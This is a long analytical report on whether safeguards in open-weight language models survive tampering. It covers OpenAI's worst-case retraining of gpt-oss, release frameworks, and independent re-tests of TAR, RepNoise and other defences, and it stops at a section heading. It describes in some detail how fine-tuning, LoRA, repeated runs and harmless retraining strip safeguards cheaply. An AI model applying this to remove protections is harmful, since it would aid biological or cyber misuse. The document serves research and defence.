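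Sceptics can answer that the problem has received plenty of attention and that the results are poor. The same survey cites 26 papers on methods of this kind. Outside testers have usually broken these defences much sooner than expected from the developers' own figures, and the defences that survived several rounds of fine-tuning tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

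The record is bad, but it doesn't show that outsiders have broken every proposed defence. Most of the 26 papers date from 2025, and Casper and colleagues cite only three outside studies when they say that even purpose-built defences have failed. The failures also reveal less if the defences share a weakness, since breaking twenty such methods may show only that one weakness. Casper and colleagues suggest approaches that might avoid it, such as running the resistance training for much longer, building it into pretraining or training against a wider range of attacks. They also say that methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits. The argument from neglect is therefore more persuasive for the less explored approaches than for variations on methods that have already failed.

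Even where the case for partial resistance is persuasive, it supports research into defences, but not reliance on them. A reader of *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* warned that calling defences promising might lead policymakers to expect them in time for the most powerful systems. The reply in the comments conceded that nobody knows whether such safeguards are possible.

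Several organisations are putting more resources into the field. In 2026 Base Labs, the research arm of the AI infrastructure company Baseten, announced a collaboration with Hugging Face and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to the Italian technology news site TecnoAndroid, the three will develop and publish methods for training, evaluating and monitoring the safety of open-weight models, and the evaluations will measure how well a model withstands tampering.

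Base Labs' *Our research agenda* promises a "safety stack" for organisations that hesitate to use open models because they don't trust them. Its examples are hidden trigger words and censorship, which a model may already have when an organisation gets it. It does not discuss people who remove safeguards afterwards. The lab could still help by publishing defences that fail. *A note from the lab* commits it to publishing its research "without exception", and a public record of failed defences would make it easier to tell whether they keep failing for the same reason.

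AE Studio (2026), a software company that also does alignment research, described joint work with Anthropic in an August press release. Amodei had singled out this research as possibly promising. The method confines certain kinds of dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, to separate modules during training, which the developer removes before release. Judd Rosenblatt, the company's chief executive, said the released model behaved as if it had never learned the material, even after simulated attackers tried to train it back in. The press release does not give the length or cost of those attacks.

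## The case for assuming the safeguards will be removed

Nobody yet knows whether tamper resistance will ever work well, but a developer with a finished model still has to decide whether to publish it. Under the third view, the developer should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, find out how dangerous the model could then become, and publish the weights only if that danger is acceptable. Other defences, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials, have to deal with the misuse that remains.

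In symbols, the developer publishes the weights θ only if:

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_B} K(A(\theta)) < T$$

Here 𝒜<sub>B</sub> is the set of changes that an attacker with budget B could make, and A(θ) is the model after one of those changes. K measures the changed model's harmful capability, and T is the level at which it becomes unacceptable. A safeguard counts only if it survives every change in the set, in which case it counts in full. Refusal training therefore counts for almost nothing.

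Developers have usually tested open models with their safeguards in place. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that reports on earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would not use the model as released. Tse and colleagues add that removing the safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Refusal rates are therefore likely to mislead most about the largest models.

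### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and doubted that a little extra training would change that.

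The hypothetical attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could collect specialist data but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first trained a version of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one copy further in biology and another in hacking, using OpenAI's most effective in-house methods.

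OpenAI calls its danger line "High" capability. A model reaches it in biology if it could give a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared their retrained models with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. For biology they also used three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology results were as follows:

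| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is obscure outside the field | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
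| Fixing faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

A refusal rate can reveal little about a model's abilities. The released model scored zero on the long written questions because it refused every one, but the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model remained weak at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model in this comparison, including o3, scored below 42%, the median for a group of 19 scientists with doctorates.

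SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528. The paper's main finding, that the retrained model falls short of o3, therefore depends on OpenAI's own tests and is less clear from the four done with SecureBio.

For cybersecurity, the researchers tested the models on contest puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program, and on simulated networks that take a sequence of steps to break into. The extra training raised scores on professional-level puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models got through a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and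 training on hacking did little to fix them.

An attacker can also have a model attempt the same task repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles. Someone looking for flaws in public code on their own machine could tolerate that many failures, but an intruder trying to avoid detection on a live network probably could not.

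OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available in open models but would not advance it significantly. They say their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### Limits of a developer testing its own model

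A failed attempt to make a model dangerous does not prove that nobody could succeed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and the tools they gave the model were simple. They also did not try further pretraining on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The result may also become outdated as attackers find better methods. However, few attackers have OpenAI's staff and training methods, so the test may overstate what most of them could do.

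OpenAI was also judging a model it planned to release against a danger threshold it had set itself. It asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent.

METR (2025) described the narrow terms of its review. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. Nobody asked METR whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what might happen if a biology start-up extensively retrained the model and published the result.

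METR's main remaining concern was what OpenAI meant by High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. This weakens the comparison with o3. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in laboratory procedures. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how far below High the retrained gpt-oss was.

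Even so, OpenAI disclosed more than its competitors. Casper and colleagues surveyed developers' reports on models released up to October 2025 and knew of no other frontier open model with a published test of this kind. Tse and colleagues mention safety evaluations in describing Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026, but do not say whether anyone retrained the model to be dangerous.

### Marginal risk

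OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by this marginal risk, which is how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies. Withholding a model protects almost nobody if people can already download another that can do the same harmful things.

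Marginal risk depends on what other developers have released, so it can change even if the model stays the same. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI relied partly on those two models to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capability of open models.

The comparisons could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get from those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what someone might get from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards. But a hosted model also has filters, monitoring and account bans, so a real attacker might get much less from it, and an open release could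 add more than the difference in test scores.

A series of small additions can also lead to a large risk. Let K<sub>n</sub> be the greatest harmful capability that anyone can download after n releases, and let c<sub>n</sub> be the worst-case capability of the nth model. The amount that model adds, m<sub>n</sub>, and the running total are:

$$m_n = \max(0,\; c_n - K_{n-1}), \qquad K_n = K_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

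Suppose risk becomes unacceptable at 100, the best open model is at 60, and developers may publish any model that adds no more than 5. Eight releases can then reach 100 without any of them breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed limit on absolute risk would stop the eighth release.

### Worst-case testing as a release rule

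The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote with Z.AI makes worst-case testing part of a general procedure. They consider tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release, and they want auditors to have full access to the weights. They also recommend testing other kinds of tampering, such as editing the model or merging it with another. Under the framework, the developer then compares the model with existing ones and places it in one of three zones.

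A model belongs in the green zone, where the developer may publish the weights, only if its risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone removed its safeguards or retrained it for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access, for example by limiting it to vetted researchers or offering only a hosted version, or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting sites and others outside the developer's control have to respond.

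Tse and colleagues would set the danger threshold lower for an open model than for a hosted one, because a hosted model's developer can still screen and remove users. They give no number, and recommend an overall judgement of who might misuse the model, how people will deploy it, what it can do and how well society could cope. They accept that developers may reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer that wants to publish would therefore have considerable room to rate its model green.

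The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation, and one well below them gets a simplified one. This could go wrong if the best closed models were far above the danger line, because a much weaker open model might be above it too. The red zone is meant to include such a model, but a simplified evaluation might not show that it belongs there. Tse and colleagues also note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes any test result less reliable.

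*Beyond the Binary* proposes a similar tiered system, in which developers share more capable models only under suitable conditions and withhold or restrict them when there is a credible threat of misuse. Both proposals give developers options between publishing a model and abandoning it, although restricted access is not an open-weight release.

### Defences outside the model

The American research organisation RAND (2026) proposed nine measures to make a biological attack difficult even if AI helps the attacker. Three would limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models. A fourth would expand the screening of customers and orders for the biological materials an attacker would need. Two would detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. The last three are detecting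 outbreaks early, tracing attacks to their source and responding quickly. RAND expects these three to deter some attackers as well as limit the damage.

In an interview published by RAND, lead author Steph Guerra said her team had found that removing the safeguards from open models was easy and cheap. She called tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal but said "it's unclear whether we'll ever be able to get there." She added that closed models are not tamper-proof either, and that planners should assume someone can get around any single barrier. An attacker who has information from a model must still obtain materials, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and each stage is another chance to stop the attack.

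Suppose that the safeguards in an open model stop nobody, but three later barriers each stop half of the remaining attackers. One attacker in eight would get through. If the model's safeguards also stopped half, one in sixteen would. In this invented example, the outside barriers alone stop most attackers, but an imperfect safeguard is still worth having because it halves the number who get through. The calculation assumes that getting past one barrier does not make the next one easier to pass, which may be false for an attacker with plenty of money and skill.

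RAND makes a similar distinction between attackers. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, but Guerra doubts that model safeguards alone would slow a state with a bioweapons programme. She puts more hope in detecting and tracing an attack.

Open weights weaken part of this strategy. Monitoring AI use can reveal a suspicious customer of a hosted service, but not someone running a downloaded model at home. The barriers at the materials and outbreak-response stages don't depend on seeing what the attacker asked a model. RAND warns that some of its measures will take years to build and test, and that several will lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

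The strategy is also specific to biology. Cyberattackers don't need to order DNA from a supplier who could refuse, so defenders have to find and fix software flaws and detect intruders quickly. Tse and colleagues point out that open models can help defenders, who can adapt them and run them on their own systems. That reduces the danger only if the repairs keep pace with the attacks.

### When open models reach the danger line

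Assuming that safeguards will fail lets developers keep publishing models as long as the worst version stays below the danger line. The assumption offers much less guidance once models cross that line. A developer could then keep the weights private, which gives up open release, or build a safeguard that survives the worst-case test. Society could also improve its defences enough to raise the line. Wallace and colleagues say even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and they call for work on both resistance to harmful retraining and society's defences. The third view therefore comes to depend on the research that supporters of partial resistance want to fund.

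In July 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed, hosted system, as having reached its High threshold for biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. If the same delay applied to biology, an open model would have matched ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026. This projection is rough because the estimates concern models' general capabilities.

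More recent evidence suggests that the gap between open and closed models is small in at least some areas. Guerra said the open models her team evaluated had capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models." *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares models on several stages of a cybersecurity benchmark, including writing rules to detect attacks. On every measure, the best open model and the best closed model scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, too close to rank them. The median score was still higher for closed models on most measures, including one where it was 0.96 against 0.84. The comparison between the best models is more relevant to misuse, because attackers can choose the best open model. But the benchmark covers a narrow set of tasks and does not show how many months separate the two groups.

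When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, governments and companies can see what open models may soon do and strengthen their defences. The shorter the delay before open models catch up, the less time there is to prepare. Six to twelve months is already too short for the measures that RAND expects to take years, unless work on them starts before the danger is obvious. If open and closed models gained the ability at the same time, there would be no advance warning.

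A smaller gap can also make a dangerous release look more acceptable. If closed models already have the same ability, a developer can say that its open model adds little risk, even though hosted services can still block some attackers. Once one developer publishes a model above the line, the next model of similar ability adds almost no marginal risk. A developer that considers only marginal risk would publish that second model, even though the absolute rule prohibits it.

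The absolute rule also works only if every developer who can build such a model follows it, because attackers can download any model that is published. If one developer published such a model, restraint by the others would prevent harm only to the extent that their models were more dangerous than the one already available.

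## Whether safeguards added after pretraining withstand independent tests

In most proposed defences, the developer takes a finished model that has dangerous knowledge, or that could comply with harmful requests, and trains it further so that attackers will find these weaknesses hard to exploit. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, so university groups can afford it, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods in the past few years. One of the most closely examined is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024.

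### How TAR works

The first of TAR's two phases is ordinary unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that dangerous text produced random patterns in its internal activity. This lowered the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from about 70% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks easily raised it back to 62% on average.

The second phase is meant to make the unlearning last. It repeats the following loop 750 times:

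1. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the simulated attack has got at several points along the way.
3. Work out how the original weights should change so that the same attack would get less far.
4. Work out which changes would preserve the model's performance on ordinary text.
5. Apply both sets of changes to the original weights and discard the attacked copy.

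Doing the third step exactly would require tracing the effect of every original weight through the whole simulated attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR approximates the answer by calculating which change to the attacked copy's weights would most hinder the attacker, then applying that change to the original weights.

The loop searches for weights θ that minimise the sum of two terms:

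$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{A \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\;L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

In the first term, A is one of the attacks in 𝒜<sub>train</sub>, the set the developer simulates, and A(θ) is the model after that attack. L<sub>TR</sub> is low when the attack has failed. In the second term, L<sub>retain</sub> is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text has hardly changed. The two λ values weight the terms. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the weight on resistance from 1 to 4, the average biology score after an attack fell from 40% to 35%, but the score on a general-knowledge test also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

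The method depends heavily on how L<sub>TR</sub> measures failure. Henderson and colleagues' earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's training error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but was low afterwards, so it would barely hinder an attacker who kept training. They switched to entropy, which is highest when the model treats every possible next token as equally likely. A model that still has high entropy on dangerous text after an attack is only guessing. For refusals, they instead measured whether the attacked model still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer.

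### Scrambling and self-destruction

Representation noising, or RepNoise, changes a model's internal activity without simulating any attacks. As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called a representation, which later layers use to produce the answer. RepNoise trains the model so that harmful questions and answers produce representations resembling random noise at every layer, in the hope that fine-tuning will have nothing to build on. A related method, representation rerouting, pushes the representations of harmful text in a direction unrelated to their original one. *Representation Noising* (2024) reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on 10,000 harmful examples. But an appendix describes attacks that defeated the method, and results that depended heavily on the random seed, the number that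 fixes the chance elements of training. At the same setting, the defence survived three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another.

Self-destructing defences, which descend from Henderson and colleagues' work, try to make a successful attack useless. The developer arranges the weights so that updates that teach harmful answers also damage the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a compliant model that is too incompetent to help. One recent version, SEAM, combines a penalty for predicting harmful text well with a second term that makes the model deteriorate under attack, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). However, the damage occurs only if the attacker's updates resemble those the developer planned for. TAR has a similar effect, although its designers did not intend it.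 When TAR withstood an attack, the model usually lost general knowledge as well.

### What TAR's designers reported

The first version of the TAR paper, in August 2024, claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". It described tests against 28 attacks, the longest of which ran for 5,000 steps. The revised version gives results for 26 attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other two subjects, most of them 500 steps long. Its average scores on the WMDP questions were as follows:

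| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Best rival defence, after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge, undefended | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

By these figures, TAR worked far better than any earlier method, but it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by about 11 points. The biology column is the most informative because the undefended model already scored low on chemistry and cybersecurity.

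TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, an ordinary Llama model gave harmful answers to 73% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 64% for the TAR version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3, even before any attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether people could still adapt the model for harmless purposes, a question Henderson and colleagues had left partly open. When they fine-tuned the biology version on economics, its economics score rose by five points and its score on the dangerous questions by only two. However, they warned that a user whose data happened to include some of the blocked material could end up with a model that performed poorly at everything.

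### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and RepNoise using the defended models that the designers had published. The team, from Princeton and Google, included Peter Henderson, whose earlier work started this line of research. They chose these two defences because each was published with a clear claim about which attacks it could resist. They kept mostly to those attacks, so the failures they found can't be attributed to an unfairly broad test.

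Qi and colleagues' simplest change was to repeat the attacks. Fine-tuning software normally shuffles the training examples, so two runs of the same attack produce slightly different models. The original tests of RepNoise did not shuffle them. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. The best run matters because a real attacker can also repeat an attack and keep the best result. In the two stronger of the three attack settings, the best run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. TAR's designers had reported that two particular attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score only to about 45%. Over five runs, each of the three attacks raised the score above 60% at least once.

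Qi and colleagues also rewrote the attacks using a standard training program, and these versions succeeded more consistently against both defences. They found mistakes in the original RepNoise test as well. Part of the simulated attack had trained the model to predict meaningless padding, and three-quarters of the test questions had also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

Qi and colleagues then investigated why some attacks on TAR failed. In the first few steps, the defended model's weights changed enormously, which seemed to disrupt the attacker's training. When they adjusted the attack to avoid this early instability, it restored most of the biology score every time. TAR's designers had switched to entropy because the older measure disrupted only the first steps of an attack, but their method may have relied on much the same disruption.

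Neither defence appeared to have removed what its designers intended. The RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions after training on just 100 harmless examples. The TAR model's score on dangerous biology was largely restored by training on the ordinary material its designers had meant it to keep.

An early version of TAR leaked information even without further training. It scored at chance when testers checked only which answer letter the model favoured, but above 45% when they read its full replies in its usual chat format. Retraining fixed this but made the model oversensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also made the model answer some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused, a side effect the designers' tests had missed.

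Qi and colleagues also objected to how the TAR paper summarised its results. Of the 28 attacks on the biology version, 20 were variations of one fine-tuning method on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, and both largely broke the defence, as TAR's designers had reported. The headline figure was an average over all 28. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two bring it to 70%. The average is 31%, which makes the defence look successful, although anyone who uses one of the two effective attacks gets 70%.

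Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of these findings. They traced the chat-format problem to dangerous text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and retrained the model without it. They also found that a software fault had overridden the random seeds, so the test attacks had presented examples only in orders already used to train the defence. After they corrected this, resistance to 1,000-step attacks varied with the order of the examples, but resistance to 500-step attacks held in nearly all their tests.

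The claimed resistance had therefore fallen from thousands of steps to about 500, and that figure excludes the most effective attacks. TAR's designers still report uneven resistance to LoRA and similar methods. An attacker would likely try LoRA because it needs less memory than full fine-tuning. Measured against the fastest known attack, TAR's resistance could be well below 500 steps.

Qi and colleagues' advice is mostly about how to test a defence. They recommend that designers repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst result, use established attack software, and design some attacks to target the particular defence's weaknesses. Designers should also check a wide range of the model's abilities for side effects. Before claiming to have removed knowledge, they should test whether it returns when the prompt format changes or the model is trained on unrelated text. The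 paper also advises designers to state exactly which attacks a defence is supposed to withstand, as ratings for safes do.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* says that safeguards added after pretraining may still raise an attacker's costs in some cases, and that protecting a model against accidental damage would count as progress even if determined attackers could get through. Its conference abstract warns only against "over-reliance on such methods in their current state".

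### Thousands of steps or several hundred

TAR and RepNoise fit the wider pattern that Casper and colleagues found, in which designers report that a safeguard resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that it resists several hundred at best.

Designers can honestly report stronger results than independent testers find, because they test the attacks they think of, improve the defence until those attacks fail, and then publish. The remaining weaknesses are, almost by definition, ones they did not think of. This happened during TAR's development. A two-stage attack that began with harmless text and moved on to dangerous text defeated an early version. After the designers added a short version of that attack to the training loop, the biology score after the full attack dropped from 59% to 30%. This was a real improvement, but it came only after they knew about the attack.

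Different tests also make it hard to compare defences. Hossain and colleagues examined four well-known defences and found that their designers had used different sets of harmful questions and different measures of usefulness. If one defence is reported to withstand 5,000 steps and another 500, the difference may be due more to the tests than to the defences themselves.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench* to run the same attacks on every model. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR and representation rerouting. For these five, the team used the weights those researchers had published.

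The benchmark has nine attacks. Two imitate accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. Six are deliberate fine-tuning attacks, and the ninth manipulates the model's internal activity while it runs. A search program tried 40 settings for every pairing of a model and an attack, more than 7,500 trials in all. Among the settings that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth, the team kept the one whose answers scored as most harmful on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1.

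All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74, and undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with tricks from jailbreak prompts. That attack averaged 0.84 across the models, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker would not need an unusual method.

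TAR did best of the five published defences, lowering the worst-case StrongREJECT harmfulness score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and 0.10 for blind guessing. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague and unconvincing replies, so some of the reduction in harmfulness may have come from the model getting worse at answering anything.

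The team also applied seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers, to three models with about eight billion weights. The results were similar:

- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness under deliberate attack within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the three models. SDD is a self-destructing defence.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, which is no better than guessing, and average harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70.
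- TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

One result is more encouraging for defenders. The published version of CRL, a method related to representation rerouting, did nothing against deliberate attacks. But after harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken safeguards by accident, the model defended with CRL had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

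The second comes from tuning the defences. Hossain and colleagues suspected that some methods had failed because they were designed for a weaker attacker, so they created a much milder attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful training data. They tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, to work best against this attack, then tuned the attack to work best against those defences. Tuned Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tuned version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also usually reduced the loss of general knowledge.

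The drop to 0.07 shows that a defence can work very well against a limited attack, even when the attacker can adapt. But the mild attack resembles an ordinary training job with a few bad examples mixed in. Someone who controls the weights has no reason to dilute the harmful data or stop after 64 steps. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every tuned and untuned version of both defences.

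*TamperBench* has two main gaps. Nearly all the models it tested had at most eight billion weights, far fewer than the most capable open models. Shorter trials on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, produced scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone gave no protection, but neither model had an added defence. The study also tested only whether models refuse, not safeguards that keep knowledge out of a model, such as data filtering. It is therefore weaker evidence about TAR's attempt to withhold biological knowledge, and the re-examination by Qi and colleagues is more relevant to that question.

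Both studies focus on fine-tuning, but research from 2026, including *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, has found that defences built against fine-tuning can also fail against tampering that needs no training. TAR also weakened in those tests, although it held up better than SEAM or an undefended model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is therefore an incomplete measure, since people who run a model themselves may have easier ways to get around its safeguards.

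### What a record of failures proves

One successful attack refutes a claim that a defence holds against all attacks of some kind, however many other attacks have failed. Sufficiently ambitious claims are therefore likely to be counted as failures, even when the defence did make attacks harder. Partial resistance should be judged by how much effort the successful attack took. The evidence on this is also discouraging, because repeating an attack five times or switching to standard software takes very little extra effort.

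Qi and colleagues see a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an AI system misjudge them. Leading conferences published many defences against these, which other researchers broke, and still regularly break, by making small changes to the attack or correcting minor errors in the code. The parallel is a good reason to distrust a new defence until outsiders have tried to break it. It is less useful for deciding whether a good defence is possible, because weak testing may have let bad methods through.

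Outsiders have tested twelve of the dozens of defences that researchers have proposed, ten in *TamperBench* plus RepNoise and SEAM. All twelve share the weakness of modifying a model that has already learned how to produce harmful answers, and several work by disturbing its internal representations. Their failures are much weaker evidence about methods that work differently.

More computing power might improve even the existing methods. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64, the resulting model resisted real attacks for longer. They stopped at 64 mainly to limit the computing required. A company with a large budget could go much further than a university group, but nobody has published results from trying this on a frontier model.

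However, the defence takes many more training steps than it withstands. The defender ran 64 simulated attack steps in each of 750 rounds, or 48,000 in total, and got fairly consistent protection against about 500 steps of real attack. That is nearly 100 simulated steps for each real step resisted. This is only a rough comparison, because steps vary in size, and the defender does this training once while every attacker who starts from the original release has to run a separate attack. But if protection grows only in proportion to the length of the simulated attacks, resisting 10,000 steps would take about a million simulated ones. The defender would also need to have simulated the right kinds of attack.

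In the most informative failures, harmless training brought the dangerous answers back. These failures show that the defences had only hidden an ability the model still had, and they suggest that the ability will return whenever someone finds a way around the defences. This is a serious problem for methods that try to suppress knowledge a model already has, but it does not arise in the same way for a model that never learned the material.

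## Whether leaving dangerous data out of training lasts longer

A developer who leaves dangerous material out of the training data doesn't have to suppress that knowledge in the model later, and an attacker has to teach it to the model.

The attacker's cost then has two parts:

$$C_{\text{recover}} \approx C_{\text{data}} + 6NDp$$

C<sub>data</sub> is the cost of finding and preparing suitable text. N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens the attacker trains on, and p is the price of one arithmetic operation. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so it costs about 6NDp. The data and training costs are both small for someone removing refusals. Filtering should raise C<sub>data</sub>, because the attacker needs specialist text, and D, because the model has more to learn.

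### Building a model that never learned

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in August 2025. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models for research, or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their filter had four stages:

1. A language model reads expert-selected papers on sensitive biology and lists technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing.
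2. A program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents, reads each remaining document and estimates how likely it is to contain sensitive material.
4. Documents that score above a threshold drop out, and the others return to the training set.

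Building and running the filtering system took 0.83% of the computing needed to train one model. The filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues chose to lose some harmless biology text rather than let sensitive text through.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered versions. The stricter of their two main filters did without the classifier and discarded every document that the word list flagged, more than 8% of the total. The looser filter used the classifier in the final phase of training, when the model reads more specialised and higher-quality text, and removed about 5% of the documents in that phase. Before any attack, the models scored as follows:

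| | Unfiltered | Stricter filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, each answer assessed alone | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25% on the first three rows. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. On multiple choice they stayed nine or ten points above guessing, possibly because they had picked up general tricks for such questions. Filtering didn't clearly harm general ability. The looser filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improves a model.

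### Ten thousand steps of retraining

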